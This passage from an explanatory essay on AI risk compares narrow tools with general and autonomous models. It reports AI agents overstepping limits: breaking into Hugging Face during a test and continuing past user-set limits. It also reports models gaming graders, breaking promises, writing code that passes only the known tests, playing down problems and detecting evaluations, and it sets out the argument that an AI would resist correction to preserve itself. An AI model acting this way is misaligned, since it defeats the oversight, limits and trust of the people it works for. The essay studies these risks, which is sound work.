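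RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 leading biological tools for their potential for misuse and found that 13 were of high concern and another 15 needed individual assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 61.5% of the leading tools with high misuse potential are fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards. Developers don't seem to guard the riskier tools more closely, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it is to obtain.

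Limits aimed at general systems would mostly not apply to these tools. *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively small model, trained on good genetic data, can design new bacteriophages. Such a model could fall far below Aguirre's proposed cap on computation, and it would also fall outside his strict liability rules because it is narrow and passive.

The best opportunities to prevent harm may come after the design stage, because somebody still has to turn a digital sequence into genetic material, assemble it and test it. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. According to Pappas, Microsoft found that AI-designed sequences for toxic proteins could get past these checks, and software patches then reduced the weakness. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a November digest in Homeland Security News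 Wire's *Our Picks*.

### Surveillance and military targeting

A narrow tool can also do great harm when it works as its owner intended. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system that combines data from sources such as cameras, phones and checkpoints to list people for investigation. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The software only sorted people, and officials decided what happened to them, sending 15,683 to what the government called education and training and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

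The US military's Maven Smart System is harder to classify because it serves one military purpose but reportedly uses a general model. Palantir, a data analytics company, built Maven to combine satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications, identify possible targets, and recommend weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the general model, Anthropic's Claude, is used to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

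Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later reports put the number of children killed at 120 or 123.

Much of the public account comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a military facility.

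Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that some staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also pointed to cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Speed alone doesn't explain the failure, because 42 desks staffed around the clock could have given each of 1,000 targets a separate one-hour check within a day.

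Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. If so, staff may have been relying on Maven for a check that it at the time did poorly or not at all.

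According to The New Indian Express, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Members of Congress asked in March whether Maven had identified the target and whether a person had verified it, and the Pentagon has not publicly answered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Former military officials told Semafor that the fault lay with people, who had given Maven outdated data.

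On this account, Minab is mostly a narrow-tool failure, because an outdated record would have misled a purely narrow system too. The main doubt is whether Claude's breadth contributed indirectly, since its ability to rank targets and draft legal arguments may have let the military approve so many strikes so quickly. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes the former US official Steven Feldstein, who says these systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible and don't address whether faster strikes will win a war.

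### Ngo's survey of risks without general agents

In 2021 Richard Ngo, whose objections to Drexler concerned general agents, surveyed risks that do not depend on such agents. He called the survey very speculative.

Ngo thought the main political danger was totalitarianism. In his view, moral progress such as the abolition of slavery came largely from concern among elites, backed by public pressure, and less from the bargaining power of the people they had mistreated. Public pressure may fail if AI lets a small group enforce its rule without the help of many people. The more of that work AI does, the smaller the group can be, and at the extreme one dictator could hold power indefinitely. AI might also increase inequality by reducing the value of human labour, much as engines reduced the value of horses. This worried Ngo mostly because inequality could make totalitarianism easier.

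Ngo also expected narrow AI to be good at manipulating people. Developers can collect plenty of feedback on what persuades people, and the data stay useful because human psychology changes slowly. He distinguished propaganda aimed at voters from stronger techniques aimed at particular politicians. He expected elites to act quickly against the stronger techniques, since they would be the main targets, but thought propaganda would be harder to stop. He thought AI-driven addiction could become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe.

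AI could make great-power conflict more likely by making nuclear forces easier to destroy or very powerful new weapons cheap to build. Bad information could do the same. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* relays a CNN report that AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake was discovered only after US forces had moved to make the ship accept an inspection. The report does not identify the kind of AI involved, so it is weak evidence about narrow tools, but a single intelligence error could plausibly start a much larger conflict.

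Ngo was less worried about software that controls essential services such as power grids, because he expected ordinary precautions to deal with such a predictable problem. One reader pointed out in reply that the rules introduced after the flash crash had failed to protect investors in another crash in August 2015.

Ngo was also concerned about harm to AI systems themselves. If some systems can suffer and are useful, people might exploit them on the scale of factory farming. He found brain emulations easier to reason about because they would resemble people. Their owners could copy, edit or delete them, which would make legal rights hard to enforce. This risk doesn't require an AI to take any harmful action, but it does depend on which systems are conscious, and an emulation of a person would hardly be a narrow tool.

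Ngo originally included a section criticising what Ngo called a "slow-rolling catastrophe", an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that systems pursuing easily measured goals would gradually replace human judgement in steering society. For example, a police force might come to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. Ngo objected that a narrow system couldn't do this on a large scale, because it would also have to distort surveys and overcome people who tried to correct it, which takes broad reasoning and planning.

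Christiano replied that he had never meant narrow systems without agency. The systems in his scenario understand the world in detail, and people do the trial and error, selecting systems by results they can measure. Ngo then removed the section from one of the two published versions. They still disagreed about how likely the scenario was, but it is not an example of harm from narrow tools.

### What limits these harms

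A narrow tool works in a known domain, so its owner and regulators can often foresee what might go wrong. Its use is chosen by a person, who can stop or be punished. The tool can't switch to another task. Knight Capital's trading software lost a large sum in 45 minutes, but it could not hide the error from staff or try to find a way to keep running.

Knowing the domain helps less if a single failure in it could be catastrophic. An exchange can pause trading and cancel bad trades, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread between people. This probably makes biological design the most likely way for one narrow tool to contribute to a global disaster.

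Leaving a decision to a person does not prevent harm when that person wants to cause it, and at Minab people apparently trusted the system to detect what they had missed. States are also hard to punish. Hindustan Times reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but the mission's findings are not binding. A government can combine several narrow tools, such as face recognition and phone monitoring, into a form of control that none of them could provide alone.

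A tool's inability to change tasks matters less if another system can operate the tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that agents built on language models can already choose and run some specialised biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs.

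## Risks that come from breadth

Even a chatbot that only answers questions, and can't trade shares or run laboratory software, can contribute to many more kinds of harm than a loan-scoring model, because people ask it about almost everything. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning the effects of widespread use across society. Breadth adds something different to each class.

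Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. A narrow voice-cloning program is enough to fake a phone call from a relative. A general model can also write the script, translate it, and answer the criminal's questions about banking, so one person can attempt a fraud that used to take several people.

Malfunctions include invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. Bengio and colleagues also count loss of control as a malfunction, though that risk depends much more on systems acting by themselves. They cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A narrow medical tool could do equally badly, but people also use general models for jobs nobody has tested them on, and one fault in a general model can affect many different products.

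The main systemic risks concern jobs and people's ability to think for themselves. If a narrow tool replaces translators, some of them can become editors or customer-service agents, but a general model may threaten all three jobs at once. This is still mostly a forecast, since Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment by late 2025, only signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. They also report early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. Depending on a route planner may weaken someone's sense of direction, but taking every question to a chatbot could leave them out of practice at many more skills.

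### Testing without a list of uses

Wang and colleagues describe four ways in which general-purpose AI differs from task-specific AI for a regulator: it is harder to test, it raises new legal problems, it involves more companies, and its makers can't point to one purpose for the rules to address. A bank's loan-scoring model, for example, has one purpose, while the general model behind its staff assistant can be used for many.

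To test the loan model, the bank could hold back 10,000 past loans. If the model misjudges 800 of them, its error rate is 8%, give or take about half a percentage point. The bank can also calculate the rate separately for men and women, or for different ethnic groups. The test is limited because borrowers may behave differently in a recession and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Still, the bank knows what the model is for, what kind of input it will receive and what counts as a mistake.

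The bank might test the assistant with 500 questions about its products and find that 97% of the answers are right. Then one employee asks it to summarise a complaint, another to draft a letter to a court, and a third to check a spreadsheet. The 97% doesn't apply to any of these jobs, and the bank can't write a test for every job because it doesn't know what staff will ask next.

The model's developer will have tested broader abilities, such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues think scores on such tests are often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks. A different prompt or fine-tuning can also change the model's behavior. Song and colleagues say that simple choices in how researchers set up tests of an AI system's values can greatly change the results.

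Many of the assistant's tasks also have no agreed right answer. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds point out that a summary can mislead by omitting something important, even if every statement in it is true. Bias is harder to measure for the same reason. A model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and an error rate would not capture the difference.

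Human review is the usual safeguard, and Relins and Birks argue that it works much better for narrow tools. A loan officer who sees a score can add what the model doesn't know, such as the applicant's new job. But an officer who wants to check a summary of a 300-page file has to read the file, so the summary saves no time. This argument is strong for summaries but doesn't hold for every task. Checking a quotation or testing a spreadsheet formula usually takes less time than producing one.

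The two systems also raise different legal questions. The main concerns about the loan model are discrimination, privacy and whether applicants get an explanation. The assistant could reproduce copyrighted text or make a false and damaging claim about a customer, and the model it runs on might help someone design a weapon. Wang and colleagues note that each of these problems has its own laws and experts, so a single set of AI rules could easily miss what matters in one of them.

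Liability is also harder to assign when the assistant causes harm. A bank and its supplier often develop a loan model together, and both know its purpose. With the assistant, one company may have developed the model, another fine-tuned it and a third built the software around it. Courts generally don't hold companies liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a court may struggle to tell an original defect from one added later. Wang and colleagues don't think these difficulties excuse the original developers, who are few and have a great deal of control over what everyone else can build.

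### One flaw in many products

Companies often build on the same few models because that is cheaper than training their own. If ten products use one model, they can all make the same mistake.

Suppose ten systems judge the same case, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the systems are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the chance is 5%.

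| Outcome | Ten independent systems | Ten copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one is wrong | 40% | 5% |
| More than half are wrong | About 1 in 360,000 | 5% |
| All ten are wrong | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Ten copies of one system make no more mistakes on average than ten different, equally accurate systems, and there is a lower chance that at least one of them is wrong on a given case. But when one copy is wrong they all are, so nobody can find the error by comparing their answers. If one copy wrongly rejects a person, the other nine will too.

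Even a small shared weakness can make systems much more likely to fail together. Suppose 1% of cases contain something that makes all ten systems fail, and their errors in other cases are independent. Each system could still be wrong only 5% of the time overall, but all ten would fail together in about 1 case in 100.

Different models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more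 often when wrong, even if they came from different companies, which suggests that buying from several leading suppliers may protect a customer less than one would hope.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with models picking the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average on questions they got wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed a correct answer on about 14%. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's score too.

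Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because people will also choose a wrong option that is especially tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. It also measures agreement only on questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ of them, or 0.3%, would get no interview. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. If each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% would still get none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

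A shared model still helped some applicants. In a version where each firm could hire only one person, those who found work got jobs they liked more, because the highest-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse at hiring the best people.

Narrow tools can also cause shared failures. Robodebt applied one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people, and every lender in a country could buy the same credit-scoring model. But a general model can carry the same flaw into unrelated fields. If it tends to misread double negatives, that could affect a contract reader, a hospital's message-sorting system and a recruitment tool. A trick that gets one of these products to follow instructions hidden in a web page may also work on the others.

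Bengio and colleagues warn that several AI agents could fail together if they use the same base model, but they found little evidence of this in deployed systems. The developer of a shared model can also fix a flaw for every customer at once, though this doesn't help people who have downloaded their own copy and don't update it.

### Help with a whole project

A harmful project usually takes several kinds of skill. The drug-design software that produced thousands of possible toxic molecules did not help make them. A general model could in principle explain the science, plan the work and suggest why an experiment failed. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

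Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

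Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference far from statistically significant. People with AI did better at growing cells: 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, but this difference was just short of significance. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

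AI may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When the researchers combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

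The trial also provides little evidence about help with a complete project, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to organise all of this. A broad adviser might be most useful for this organising work, or might fail at it in ways the trial could not detect.

AI seems to help novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The paper also suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with programming.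 One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. If robots take over more laboratory work, an attacker's lack of practical skill may be less of an obstacle.

The models in Hong's trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic judges its newer models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called this decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

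Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but isn't convinced that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that most of Anthropic's case rests on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its judgement lacking. Such exercises are probably slow to repeat, a drawback when a new model arrives every couple of months.

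Anthropic restricts access as well as relying on these judgements. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Organisations that want the full version for biology can apply to a verification programme. Most people who ask about biology research have good reasons, so the block mainly affects legitimate users. A company that sold only a translation tool would not have to decide whether to block them.

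Some people try to misuse these models. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. The headline goes further than this description, since dangerous research isn't necessarily an attempt to build a weapon. Still, these cases suggest that trials with novices may miss some of the people who matter most.

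### Rules for models and rules for uses

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Bengio and colleagues point out that the Act uses this phrase for models that pose a risk of large-scale harm, whereas they use it for the effects of widespread use. Helping someone make a biological weapon is therefore malicious use in their classification, but can be a systemic risk in EU law.

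In the text that entered into force in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations to the group, and a developer can argue that its model should be exempt. Developers of models in the group must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

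Wang and colleagues object to rules that depend on measures like this. Computation is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to how a model will cause harm. A rule that covers every use of a general model has to leave out most of what makes each use risky, so they would usually regulate the use instead. Under that approach, a lender that discriminates would break the same law whether it used a general model, a narrow one or a spreadsheet.

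Another objection to computation limits is that they can cover harmless systems, such as climate models, and miss dangerous ones. The climate example hardly applies to the EU's rule, which covers only general-purpose models. The risk of missing some models is more serious. By Epoch AI's estimates, the original GPT-4 is above the EU's limit, while the more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it. The automatic test would therefore miss DeepSeek-V3.2, though the Commission could add it by a separate decision.

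Rules about technology can also encourage people to work around them. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky.

They allow exceptions. A rule can target the technology itself when regulating its use would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and clearly linked to the technology, and the benefits exceed the costs. Their examples include an engineered pandemic, where punishing those responsible afterwards would be too late. This brings them fairly close to the EU on the most extreme risks. They would also strengthen barriers outside AI, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, which work whether an attacker gets advice from a chatbot or a textbook.

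A public agency choosing a system can follow the simpler rule of preferring a narrow tool where one is workable. If none is, Relins and Birks want the agency to record why it needs a general model. For example, a police force can compare faces with a narrow tool that has a known error rate, but it may find no narrow tool that can summarise every kind of witness statement.

Like Wang and colleagues, they classify a product by its underlying model rather than by how it is presented. If a general model does any step of the work, even extracting names from a report for another program to use, they would treat the whole system as general-purpose. Many products that look specialised would therefore count as general-purpose.

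Relins and Birks also want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have worked out how to test it on particular policing tasks. That is a demanding standard. Officers also write bad summaries, and if a model would make fewer mistakes than they do, a pause would mean more mistakes. A force might want to exempt low-stakes paperwork, but Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can reliably identify it in advance. A supervisor may later read a routine incident summary when deciding whether someone is in danger.

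## Risks that need breadth and autonomy together

A supervisor who doubts an AI summary can read the file and decide without the summary. That protection weakens when a system acts on its own conclusions over many steps. Researchers fear two large harms from systems that are both broad and autonomous. One is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. The other is that AI could take over so much of the work of the economy and government that people lose their influence over both, even if no system misbehaves.

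### The argument for loss of control

The argument depends on a system having four properties. First, it needs broad knowledge of the world, including the things that give people power, such as money, computers and people's trust. Second, it must plan over long periods, choosing an action now for its effect much later. Third, it must have a goal that its makers did not intend, because otherwise its plans would serve them. Finally, it must know that it is an AI system and that people can test it, retrain it or switch it off.

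A system with all four could infer that people would correct its goal if they noticed it, and that this correction would make the system less likely to achieve the original goal. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so the argument does not assume that the system wants to harm anyone.

| System | Broad knowledge | Long-range planning | Unintended goal | Knowledge of its own situation |
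|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | None beyond the game | Yes, but only over moves | Possible, but confined to the board | None |
| AlphaFold | None beyond molecules | None | No goal in the world; it returns a prediction | None |
| Chatbot that only answers | Yes | Limited | Possible | Some |
| General-purpose agent | Yes | Yes, over growing periods | Possible | Some |

A chess engine doesn't pose these risks because it lacks broad knowledge. It plans better than any person, but only over positions on a board, so its plans can't include a programmer or a power switch. If its makers accidentally rewarded it for capturing pieces instead of winning, the worst result would be lost games. AlphaFold also lacks broad knowledge, and it doesn't plan.

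Leading general models have at least some ability to recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI researchers write that more capable models seem more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

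An outcome that requires several steps can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. Joseph Carlsmith put the chance that powerful planners would be feasible and strongly in demand by 2070 at 52%. He put the chance that planners that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use at 40%. He then gave 65% to such systems causing very serious damage, 40% to this growing into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying all five estimates gives about 5%.

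Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. If we treat the 52% as a certainty and keep his other figures, the total is about 10%. These numbers are judgements, and most of the disagreement is about the unintended goal.

Drexler thinks that AI systems can have human-like skills without human-like goals, and he doubts that open-ended ambitions would arise by default. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, whereas developers select AI systems for useful work. On this view, a system with open-ended ambitions would be an unusual product that somebody had to build deliberately.

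Intelligence doesn't logically require open-ended goals, but even a bounded task can lead an agent to do things nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Bensinger (2026) mentions similar incidents at Anthropic in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident as one reason it was strengthening its safeguards.

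This is hard to fix because customers want an agent that gets past obstacles, and some of those obstacles are there for a reason. The abandoned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. Digital Trends reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission, or use outside tools when that was unsafe.

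Drexler's critics also point out that developers reward behaviour rather than installing a goal directly, and that several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Nobody has reported a case in which people permanently lost control of an AI system, so the full chain of events leading to that outcome is still supported only by argument. There is more evidence on whether training can give a general model aims or habits that its developers did not choose.

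### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

About 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that the model advised a bored user to try taking random expired medicines, gave tips for making money that involved theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

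In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it to teach a security class. Since the flaws were the same with or without that request, the apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered. A model trained to accept harmful requests complied with them more often than the model trained on insecure code, but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

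The leading explanation is that a language model can imitate many kinds of people. An assistant that secretly gives its users dangerous code resembles a malicious character. Making the whole model a little more like that character may fit the training examples more easily than learning a special rule about code.

OpenAI researchers found support for this in 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with morally questionable characters and became stronger after the bad training. When they strengthened the pattern in a normal model, the model misbehaved, and when they weakened it in a misaligned model, its behaviour improved. Further training on a few hundred good examples mostly reversed the damage. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes another experiment that fits the same explanation, in which a model trained to give the 19th-century names of birds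 also began to express 19th-century views about women.

A narrow tool trained on Betley's examples could write insecure code, but it could not answer questions about history or give advice to someone who is bored. A general model can do all of these, so a small fault in its training on one task can affect how it does the others.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training only on health conversations also improved results on tests of deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually one of the field's most pessimistic writers, was among those who speculated that Betley's finding was good news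 because developers might not have to teach a model every good action separately.

More recent work suggests that bad behaviour doesn't always spread so far. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated on many kinds of graded work but was no worse than ordinary Claude on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It became willing to misbehave in such cases only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

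Both effects come from experiments that deliberately trained a model badly, so they show what can happen but not how often. Together, they suggest that how a model generalizes from its training depends on what it treats as similar. Betley's model seems to have learned to be a bad character, while Hacker Opus learned something closer to "do what scores well".

### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores each attempt. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

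Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that trained for capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned both on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks describing what the grader and other people preferred.

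One set of documents stated, for instance, that graders favour a compact way of writing lists in code and that users favour a longer way. The other set reversed the preferences. If R is the share of answers that use the compact form, the measure is:

gap = R(grader prefers compact) − R(grader prefers long)

If a model uses the compact form 70% of the time after the first set and 20% after the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users instead would have a negative gap. The researchers used documents because a model may treat such a preference in its instructions as a sign of a test.

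In the most serious version, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. In the documents, the grader rewarded task completion, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
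| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded task completion. So the documents made the model honest when honesty appeared to be rewarded, rather than causing an honest model to lie.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, the largest gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. An earlier design that described only one party's preference had failed this check, because a model trained to please the leadership treated whatever the documents described, even a fictional EU law, as something the leadership would agree with. The o3 checkpoints also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style as training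 went on, averaged over 14 evaluations. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less.

This is good evidence about one training run, but it may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the product OpenAI sold.

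People do see milder forms of this behaviour in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, or playing down problems. It calls this behaviour still somewhat incoherent, and calls its own account of how such motives could disempower humans speculative.

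The newest models seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan that gives agents 25 scenarios where they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies had rates above 10%. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent chances to cheat each day would still cheat at least once on about 55% of days. A low score is also slightly ambiguous, because a model that aims to please graders has a reason not to cheat if it recognises the test.

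### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to occur in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, it is:

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

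Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at coding problems and reasons about the grader in 20 of them. Of those 20, 12 succeed, compared with 32 of the other 80. Reasoning about the grader thus appears in 12 of the 44 successes, or 27%. If training makes the model's next attempts resemble its successes, the share of attempts that include this reasoning grows from 20% to 27%. After three more rounds with the same success rates, it reaches 56%.

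The paper tests this first in a very simple simulated system. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it tended to accompany actions that earned more reward, and rarer when it accompanied worse actions. If no available action displayed the trait, training could not change it. A chess engine that has no way to represent a grader is in the same position.

*Physics of RL* uses a separate mathematical model to analyze when reward-seeking should beat ordinary skill. On each task, a system can use a method suited to it, or it can work out what the grader rewards and do that. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the system uses it.

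With one task, the local method often does better because it gets plenty of practice. But if the developer spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 100 tasks, each local method gets at most 100. A strategy that works on every task can still benefit from all 10,000 if what the system learns on one task carries over fully to the rest. Adding tasks therefore favors the general strategy over the local ones.

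In this model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as there are enough different tasks. The number of tasks needed follows an approximate power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies that number by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training methods and models. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, including seeking reward.

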